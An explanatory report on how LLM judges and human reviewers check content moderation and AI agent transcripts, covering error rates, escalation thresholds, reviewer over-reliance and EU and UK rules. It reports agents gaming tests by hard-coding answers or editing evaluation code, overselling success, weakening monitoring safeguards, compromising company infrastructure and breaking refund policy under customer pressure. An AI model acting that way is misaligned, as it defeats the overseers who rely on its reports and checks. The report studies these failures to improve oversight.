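Agents have found such tricks in benchmark runs. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents returned hard-coded answers or changed the evaluation code to report success. The large AI companies do not appear to have published error rates for the judges that reward their main models. Developers would have to reread samples of rewarded runs throughout training to catch a trick before it becomes common.

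### Searching for shortcuts

The best-documented use is searching large sets of runs for behaviour that a score doesn't reveal. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is a common tool for this. The user describes a behaviour in words, and an LLM looks for it in every transcript. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, Docent can now also write a report that cites every run behind each claim, which makes the claims easier for people to check.

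*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to analyse 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. It found eight cases in which web agents had come across the answers to test questions online, although in at least two of these the agent did not use them. Some coding agents made up plausible values to pass tests.

The most serious discovery was in TAU-bench, where an agent handles an airline's customer service and an LLM plays the customer. The benchmark's official code included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, some of them taken from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to throw out the scores.

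People then checked samples of the judge's flags:

| Benchmark | What the judge looked for | Flags checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Agent broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| TAU-bench (customer service) | Right tool, wrong details | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Agent checked its own work | 31 | 100% |

These are good results, but they cover only three of the 24 questions the team asked the judge, and none of the three was about cheating. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases the judge missed, because finding a missed case in a long transcript is much harder than confirming a flag. Agents may therefore have found the answers in more than eight cases.

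A correct flag also doesn't show why a run failed. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the judge found a tool error in 98% of failed runs and in every successful run. On AssistantBench, it found a barrier such as a browser crash in 56% of failed runs and only 2% of successful ones. This difference doesn't show that these barriers cause failures, because the judge was told to flag only runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs would nearly always fail anyway. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the validity of such causal claims as an open problem.

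### Searching for broken tasks

Searches can also show that a score is too low. The AI Security Institute usually reports average pass rates, but it also analyses transcripts because averages can hide important differences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its researchers found that they had underestimated some models' hacking ability because runs in which the models refused the tasks or stopped engaging with them had counted as failures.

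Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and Transluce attributed the drop to these time-outs. Anyone can confirm a time-out from the record, so this finding depends little on the LLM's judgement. The time-outs are a debatable excuse for the newer model, because some users also need an agent to finish on time.

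Kirgis and colleagues tested whether judges could find faulty tasks in TAU-bench's airline section. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the official answers, and asked them whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers checked all 50 tasks themselves and found faults in 25. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks by hand.

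| Checker | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 72% |

Claude agreed with the researchers almost as often as Amazon's team did. The researchers had seen the judges' first results before they checked the tasks, which could have influenced their labels. But Claude also agreed with Amazon's team, which had worked independently, on 82% of tasks, so this influence probably had little effect on Claude's agreement with the researchers.

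Both judges too often attributed agents' failures to faults in the benchmark. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Flagging a sound task is a wrongful pass here, because it excuses an agent's real failure. If the researchers had removed every task that GPT-5 flagged, only 15 of the 50 would have been left, and the agents' scores would have risen partly because some difficult but fair tasks had been removed.

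Even with human checking, the choice of tasks had a large effect on scores. The researchers tested 13 models and measured the share of tasks each completed on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Kirgis and colleagues think the amount of checking should depend on the purpose. To find rare and serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, the judge should err towards flagging, because people can easily review a few false alarms. To estimate how common a behaviour is, or whether it affects success, researchers have to measure both false alarms and misses.

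One way to measure how much a judge misses is to run it on transcripts known to contain the behaviour. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 103 runs in which models tried to get around a task's rules without being prompted to, along with runs confirmed as harmless. METR found the 103 through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of odd scores. Cheating that uses no telltale words and produces a normal score would be harder to find with these methods, so a judge's recall on this set is probably higher than its recall on all cheating.

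Another option is to use software only to organise the material. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* describes an interactive map of agents' actions that a reviewer can explore and search to decide whether a run involved cheating. This avoids errors in an LLM's verdict, but the reviewer can still miss cases and has more to read.

### Reviewing a company's own agents

AI companies also use automated monitoring to detect improper actions by agents working on the companies' own systems. If the monitoring misses an improper action, the agent may go on doing damage. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and later extended its monitoring. In its September account, OpenAI does not say how many transcripts the monitors examined or how many flags people confirmed.

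Agents may also be able to interfere with the monitoring. Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an October incident report from the company described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A company therefore has to keep agents from changing the software that checks them.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce ran judges on about 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete, or evaded monitoring, for example by weakening a review process without permission.

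| Severe cases flagged | SWE-chat | Transluce's own transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Evading monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, about half of the SWE-chat flags would be mistakes. But they flagged almost nothing in Transluce's own transcripts, so they can hardly have had an error rate that high there. At the same error rate, no more than about ten of the roughly 180 SWE-chat flags would be wrong. However, the public SWE-chat transcripts may have been harder to judge, and the percentage flagged doesn't show how many offences the judges missed.

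Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring after an agent has acted, as well as classifiers that can block actions. Such monitoring limits the damage only if someone follows up on the flags in time.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They had less access to information than Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators, and expect different terms for future reviews.

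The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Reviewers working this way can examine a company's reasoning but can't measure how many improper actions the monitoring misses.

Even an accurate judge can't flag a run if it doesn't receive the transcript. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, discusses an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test or a monitor, so a judge's results on test transcripts may not hold for ordinary work.

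### Scoring customer service agents

In customer service, a wrongful pass can cost the company or its customer money. Kapoor and colleagues found several examples in the TAU-bench runs. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. An ordinary benchmark would score these runs the same as one in which the agent only failed to help.

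Kirgis and colleagues took 13 TAU-bench tasks in which the simulated customer, as real customers sometimes do, pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. They used an LLM judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in, counting a run only if the agent took or promised a forbidden action after the customer had pressed for it. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two had similar success rates on the benchmark, so an airline that compared only those rates would miss the difference. Kirgis and colleagues do not report precision or recall for this judge, so the size of the gap is less certain than their count of faulty tasks.

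No company appears to have published an error rate for a judge that scores live customer service conversations. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' test of a food-ordering agent, in which the automated quality gate missed all 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. A company could check some of its judge's verdicts against its accounts, which would show any refund above the permitted amount, whether or not the judge flagged it. People would still have to read a sample of the conversations the judge passed to find cases where an agent gave a customer false information or wrongly refused a refund, because the accounts would not show these.

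## Experiments on handing cases to people and on how well people check

Platforms and developers often let a judge decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This works well only if most of the judge's mistakes are among the cases people see and people correct them.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Escalation starts with a confidence score for each verdict, such as the probability the model gave to its label. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the system sends every verdict that scores below it to a person.

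The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error costs $20, accepting it costs $2 on average. A $1 review is cheaper, provided that the reviewer corrects the error. In general, a review is worth its cost when:

chance of error > cost of a review / cost of an error

A platform may need different review thresholds for the two kinds of moderation error. If a review costs $1, a wrongful removal $5 and a missed violation $20, the platform should review a removal when its chance of being wrong is above 20%, and a decision to leave a post up when that chance is above 5%. If reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, these thresholds double to 40% and 10%, because each review prevents half as much loss on average.

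The confidence score also has to reliably rank wrong answers below correct ones, and Hu's tests showed that even a well-calibrated model may fail to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two agent systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

### Predicting when a moderation model is wrong

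Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to estimate whether a moderation LLM's verdict was correct. Most of the team works at the company Zefr. They had the LLM answer with a single number meaning "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this". The second model, a simple ridge regression, used three kinds of signal:

- **Probabilities.** These include the probability of the LLM's answer, its lead over the next most likely answer, and how widely the probability is spread over the top five.
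- **Stated confidence.** The LLM gives a score from 0 to 100.
- **Inconclusive answers.** The last two of the four answers show whether the LLM lacked evidence or a clear rule. A platform could send the first kind of case to a senior reviewer and the second to the people who write the policy.

The researchers also tried signals from written reasoning but left them out of the results because asking the LLM to reason first made it overconfident.

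They tested the method on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, using nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They compared it with thresholds on a single probability measure. On the texts, the trained model reduced the reported cost by 29% to 71% compared with the best single measure. On the videos, the change ranged from a 44% reduction to a slight increase. For two LLMs, the reported cost of using the trained model on the videos was higher than that of accepting every verdict.

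The reported savings are too large, however, because the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a charge for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each caught error. To show how much this matters, the last column recalculates the cost for GPT-4o mini on the texts, counting each error once. The calculation uses a rough estimate, based on the reported F1 scores, of how many of the LLM's 150 errors each method sent to people. A missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio the researchers used.

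| Method | Sent to people | Errors among them | Reported cost | Cost counting each error once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Best single measure | 331 | about 117 | $132 | about 245 |
| Trained model | 148 | about 105 | $38 | about 140 |

The trained model's cost is still well below the single measure's, though by 43% rather than 71%. But it saves only about 7% compared with accepting every verdict. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves nothing unless at least 64% of the reviewed cases are errors. About 71% of the cases the trained model escalated were errors, compared with only 35% for the single measure.

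If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the same thresholds would give costs of about 60 for the trained model and 66 for the single measure. Both would cut costs by more than half, and the choice of signal would matter much less. All of these figures assume that reviewers correct every error they receive, as does the triage simulation by Tonneau and colleagues.

### What a guarantee covers

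A threshold that works on one batch of labelled examples may have worked partly by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then uses a calibration set of human labels, with about 500 in the main experiments:

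1. Start with a very high threshold and count how often people disagree with the verdicts above it.
2. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
3. If the limit is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop when the limit exceeds the target, and use the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose people disagree with 12 (6%) of the 200 verdicts above the threshold. The upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If they disagree with 16 (8%), the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

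The team tested this on LLMs choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A cheap model judged first, and cases where its confidence was low went to stronger models. If no model's confidence was high enough, the system gave no verdict, and a person could decide. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits.

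The guarantee assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of cases the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues mildly violated this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the method still met its targets over 90% of the time. New slang or a new kind of scam could change a platform's posts much more. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites work in which such guarantees failed after the data changed unless researchers verified them again.

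The guarantee also covers only the average accuracy of accepted verdicts. If 90% of those verdicts concern English posts and the judge is right on 95% of them, it can be right on just 45% of the rest and still reach 90% overall.

Overall agreement is the wrong target when violations are rare, because a judge that confidently passes every post could meet a guarantee of 99% agreement without finding a single violation. A platform would need a separate target for the share of violations its judge finds.

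Later methods accept more verdicts or offer different guarantees. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. Its guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that misses the target. In tests on judge models from 2024 with a 10% limit on errors, the error rate averaged just under 10%, but the method accepted between 25% and 98% of verdicts, depending on the model and benchmark. With a 5% limit, it accepted only 7% of even the largest judge's verdicts on one benchmark, so people would have had to decide the other 93% of cases.

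*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second kind of automated evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining, so it accepts more verdicts than a method that uses only one. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops a related guarantee for changing data and warns that such guarantees do not show that a judge is unbiased, accurate or fit to decide alone.

### Errors made with high confidence

No threshold can catch an error that the judge makes with confidence above it. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how common such errors are when models choose the better of two answers. One benchmark, RewardBench, contains mostly ordinary comparisons. The other, JudgeBench, has harder questions about knowledge, mathematics, logic and code. The table gives the share of each judge's errors that it made with a confidence of at least 0.9:

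| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

GPT-6 was wrong on about 112 of the 1,500 RewardBench pairs. If people reviewed every verdict below 0.9, they would see about 66 of these errors. The other 46 would be among the roughly 1,300 verdicts accepted without review. At the same rates, a million verdicts would contain about 31,000 errors that no person saw.

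A higher threshold would catch some of these, but not all. Jev gave its answer a probability of 1 on 2,332 items from three benchmarks, and 2.2% of those answers were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. GPT-6 and Jev were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the items. Some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. A member of the team rechecked 26 answers from one benchmark that both judges had supposedly got wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the labels for 24 of them.

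A judge's confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy when something about the material misleads it. In pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, Jev's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or above was 7.9%, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When three models had to check answers for false statements without a reference text, they were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

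A second opinion from another model does little to find confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave 83 of Jev's confident errors to three stronger LLMs. On 82 of them, the three models' median verdict was the same wrong answer. Showing the second model the first verdict can also mislead it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false earlier verdict could change an AI judge's decision even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself.

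People therefore also need to check a random sample of confident verdicts, because the platform can't otherwise know how many are wrong. If reviewers found 14 errors in 400 such verdicts, the estimated error rate would be 3.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 6%. Rare violations require much larger samples, as the arithmetic on audits showed.

For transcript judges, the sample should include transcripts from each agent, because a judge's error rates can differ between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns of this difference.

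Labelled examples from the actual workload also help in choosing the threshold. Li and colleagues used Jev as a first judge and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. When they chose the threshold that looked best on about 100 local labels, the combination had about a 45% chance of being over two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. A more cautious rule, which allowed for the small sample, reduced this chance to about 5% but escalated more cases. In a live test on two difficult new sets of questions, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of cases.

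### When reviewers see the judge's answer first

Reviewers may not correct every error sent to them. If they caught half of the 66 errors referred under GPT-6's threshold, 79 of the original 112 would remain. They might miss errors partly because they often see the model's verdict before they decide.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of presenting an LLM's advice. They asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed and report illegal posts under the right section of German law. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested section with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several sections. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

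| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments for and against made people much better at resisting wrong advice, even though the researchers had slanted the arguments towards the same wrong section. The arguments helped most when that section was a plausible alternative. People rarely followed a clearly irrelevant suggestion, whichever form it took.

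Which design is better depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way outside the experiment, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports than the arguments once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time, though the 4.7-point difference behind that estimate could be due to chance. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would choose the correct section in about 85% of cases with the single suggestion and 82% with the arguments, so both groups would do worse than the AI alone. In the experiment, where the AI was right half the time, both groups did better than the AI.

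The participants were ordinary users. Trained moderators might be better at rejecting wrong advice, or worse if they had seen the model be right thousands of times.

Extra explanation does not always change what people do. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested showing people LLM-written analysis alongside a model's predictions of income and of how likely offenders were to commit another crime. It measured over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong decisions that people repeated. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance, whether people saw it all at once or one part at a time.

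### When the team does worse than its better member

A reviewer can lower a judge's accuracy by overturning correct verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects 5 of its 10 errors but reverses 7 of its correct verdicts leaves 88 right.

This outcome is common. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

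A person and an AI working together can do better than either alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether court cases meet the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond. The assisted reviewers generally did better than both the unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone. They sometimes followed wrong recommendations, but they caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. This task may suit a person working with an AI because the reviewer can check each requirement separately.

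### Judging before seeing the verdict

One way to prevent over-reliance is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has decided. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) summarises experiments in which people who saw an LLM's answer first were significantly more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong.

Those experiments show that seeing the verdict first affects people's judgement, but not that reviewers reach better final decisions if they decide before seeing it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that professionals record their own conclusion and confidence before seeing the LLM's output, but calls the benefit an open question. Writing down a wrong conclusion might make someone less willing to accept a correction from the LLM.

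The case for blind review is stronger in audits because their purpose is to measure the judge's error rate. If a judge errs on 10% of cases and reviewers who see its verdicts accept half of those errors, the measured error rate will be about 5%. Blind reviewers also make mistakes, but not because they saw the judge's verdict.

### People checking agents' work

Someone who reviews an agent's run has more material to read, and much of it may be the agent's own account of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants supervised the agent while it worked. On one task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. On another, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and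 the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

In the second study, people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced across the summaries, which could explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

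For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four results with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
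| Average time to recognise a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts of accepted errors can be calculated from the reported averages. The new interface saved time but did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two correct results that had been rejected with the original display. When people missed an error, they were also more confident with the new interface, so a reviewer's confidence would be a poor way to decide which reviews need a second look.

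A better display can still help people find facts in a transcript. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised accuracy from 80% to 93% on questions such as which files an agent had produced and how it had spent its time, and people answered faster. Answering those questions is easier than deciding whether the agent succeeded, because the reader knows what to look for.

### Errors that automatic checks have passed

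Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people find an agent's errors when nothing warns them. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. Participants had been told that the check covered only basic functions. The tasks with silent defects resemble a case where an LLM judge wrongly passes a run and a person has the last chance to notice.

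People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time may have been spent on the repair itself.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A developer should therefore choose reviewers who understand the work they are checking, not only the AI tools.

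Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people fixed about the same share of defects before a visible failure as after one.

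### Fatigue and rare errors

Participants in these experiments encountered errors often, but a moderator checking a good judge's verdicts may read hundreds of correct ones before the next mistake. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the monitoring goes on longer.

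Workload has a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review of aviation, medical and military studies that found people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they have a lot to attend to. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that people who verify LLM labels gradually start accepting them passively as they tire. Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it is better evidence that workload reduces checking in content moderation than of how large the effect is.

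*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of the positive items when those items were rarer. In one experiment, when 10% of items were positive, individuals missed more than half of them.

Combining several people's judgements reduced errors in most conditions, but not when each person alone missed more than half of the positives. If three reviewers each independently miss 55% of violations, a majority vote misses about 57%. A platform looking for rare violations could instead review again anything that at least one reviewer flags. The three reviewers together would then miss only about 17% of violations, but they would also raise more false alarms.

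*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests planting tests of vigilance in the work and rewarding people for finding the LLM's errors. Planting known errors would also make errors more common. If a queue of 1,000 verdicts contains 10 real errors, adding 100 planted ones raises the share of errors from 1% to 10% and increases the reading by a tenth. Even 10% may be too low, given how many positives people missed at that rate in the labelling experiment.

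Planted errors also show how much reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find errors in 1.2% of a judge's confident verdicts and catch 60% of the planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the true error rate is about 2%. The true rate would be higher if the planted errors were easier to spot, and they could well be if the platform made them up instead of using its judge's real mistakes.

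## Legal duties and proposals for arranging human review

EU law requires platforms to publish error figures for automated moderation and to involve people in appeals. It does not specify how to measure the errors. It also leaves open whether a person must read every appeal, and the main proposals for human review disagree on this.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a report at least once a year that gives "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation and describes the safeguards. The report must also state how many complaints users made and how many decisions the platform reversed. The DSA sets no minimum accuracy for moderation software, and its articles on moderation do not require a person to make the first decision on a post.

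Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or cuts off payments to give the user its reasons by the time the restriction starts. The platform must name the rule and the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automation in finding the post or deciding the case, and explain how to challenge the decision. It doesn't have to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, which covers a lot of spam.

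Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automation alone. Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaints duties unless their platform counts as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

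*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for the reports. Very large platforms must report every six months, within two months of the end of each period. Their first standard reports covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. A second round followed in August. Other platforms report yearly, and their first full year in the new format is 2026. A platform may correct a report after publication but must label the new version and keep all versions public for five years.

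According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about topics such as scams or the protection of minors. Comparing error rates is still difficult. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that the law's term "accuracy" is vague. Taken literally, it is a poor measure when violations are rare, and the law does not specify which posts to test or whose labels to treat as correct. The inconsistent recall figures in the first standard reports support this warning.

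### The UK codes, and the gap for transcripts

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 partly through codes of practice. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the related duties, although it may also comply in other ways. Under Ofcom's codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation and appeals, but Ofcom does not prescribe a minimum accuracy.

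The codes are more specific about software that matches images against known child sexual abuse material. Under the codes, people should review an appropriate proportion of the matches, and a larger proportion when the software is less accurate. A platform could apply the same principle to an LLM judge by moving reviewers to the languages and rules where the judge makes the most mistakes.

Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act covers transcript scoring as such. Both regulate services that carry users' posts, and an agent's run on a developer's benchmark is not one. These laws therefore don't require a company that grades its agents with an LLM to measure the judge's errors, publish them or let anyone appeal. EU data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions about people, which could matter if a judge's score determined whether a customer got a refund, but would rarely matter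 for a benchmark score.

### Huang's easy and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy because many disputed posts have no agreed right answer. Even the US Supreme Court published dissents in 26 of the 43 free speech cases it decided over about 20 years. Huang therefore wants platforms to make quick, correct and transparent decisions in easy cases, and to give users good reasons and a chance to take part in hard ones.

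A case can be hard for any of four reasons:

- **The facts or context are unclear.** "Cheesehead" is a friendly name for a fan of an American football team, but it was also a wartime slur against the Dutch.
- **The rule is vague.** Facebook removed a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels under a ban on "praise" and "support" that gave no examples of either.
- **Two rules or values conflict.** The famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam shows child nudity but is also important journalism.
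- **The wording of a rule defeats its purpose.** Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that this followed the rules but restored the comment because removing it conflicted with Facebook's values and human rights law.

In Huang's proposed workflow, older classifiers first sort posts by type and decide those of clearer types, such as copyright infringement. An LLM then screens types that often need context, such as hate speech, and sends low-confidence cases to human moderators. The moderators also receive appeals, and they can ask the LLM for background and have it draft an explanation of their decision. Experts take the most important cases and those where the user is still dissatisfied.

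This gives people the cases where judgement matters most, but unless the user appealed, no person would review the hard cases that the LLM confidently gets wrong. An LLM writing the explanation may also give a convincing reason that was not the moderator's. Huang acknowledges that LLM explanations can mislead and wants users to be able to contest them.

Huang also considers LLMs too slow and expensive to replace classifiers on easy cases, and not good enough to replace experts on hard ones. The cost argument is less persuasive now that Meta reportedly uses LLMs for about half of the review requests that humans used to handle.

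### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's recommendations

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes eight recommendations. The most important for human review is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Software can flag and prioritize posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. York and McSherry also recommend that users be able to add context when they appeal, and that human moderators decide appeals promptly.

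The EFF also asks companies to disclose when they use automation, publish assessments of its effects on human rights, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. It says companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data, in conflict zones and against marginalised groups. It asks lawmakers not to force platforms to automate or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

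The EFF's evidence includes a leaked Meta figure that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of only 23%, rather than that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The software is older than today's LLMs, so the figure doesn't estimate how well they perform, but it is a reason to test each language separately.

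The EFF accepts some automated removal. It endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for platforms, which allow automated removals and suspensions when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The principle sets no numerical threshold, so a platform and its critics could both cite it to support their positions.

### The case for letting models decide more

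Supporters of wider automation point out that human review is slow to change and can harm the people who do it. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports a talk by Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive who was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. Willner argued that a platform can test a policy change on an LLM immediately, whereas retraining classifiers or outsourced moderators takes months. He has a commercial interest as a founder of the company that makes CoPE.

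The Oversight Board, which has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, says LLMs could also find violations on a scale that people and classifiers cannot reach, explain decisions better, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It adds that they could spare reviewers some of the psychological harm of looking at disturbing material. The EFF accepts the last point but notes that the people hired to train the models see similar material.

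If a model makes fewer mistakes than ordinary reviewers, requiring a reviewer to confirm each of its decisions could make the results worse. But the model's advantage may not hold for every type of violation. Bernard describes tests by Kristina Gligoric's team in which LLMs confused criticism of prohibited speech with the speech itself in at least 15% to 20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these errors. A platform could therefore automate decisions on the types of violation where a blind comparison has shown the model to be better, and keep human reviewers for the rest.

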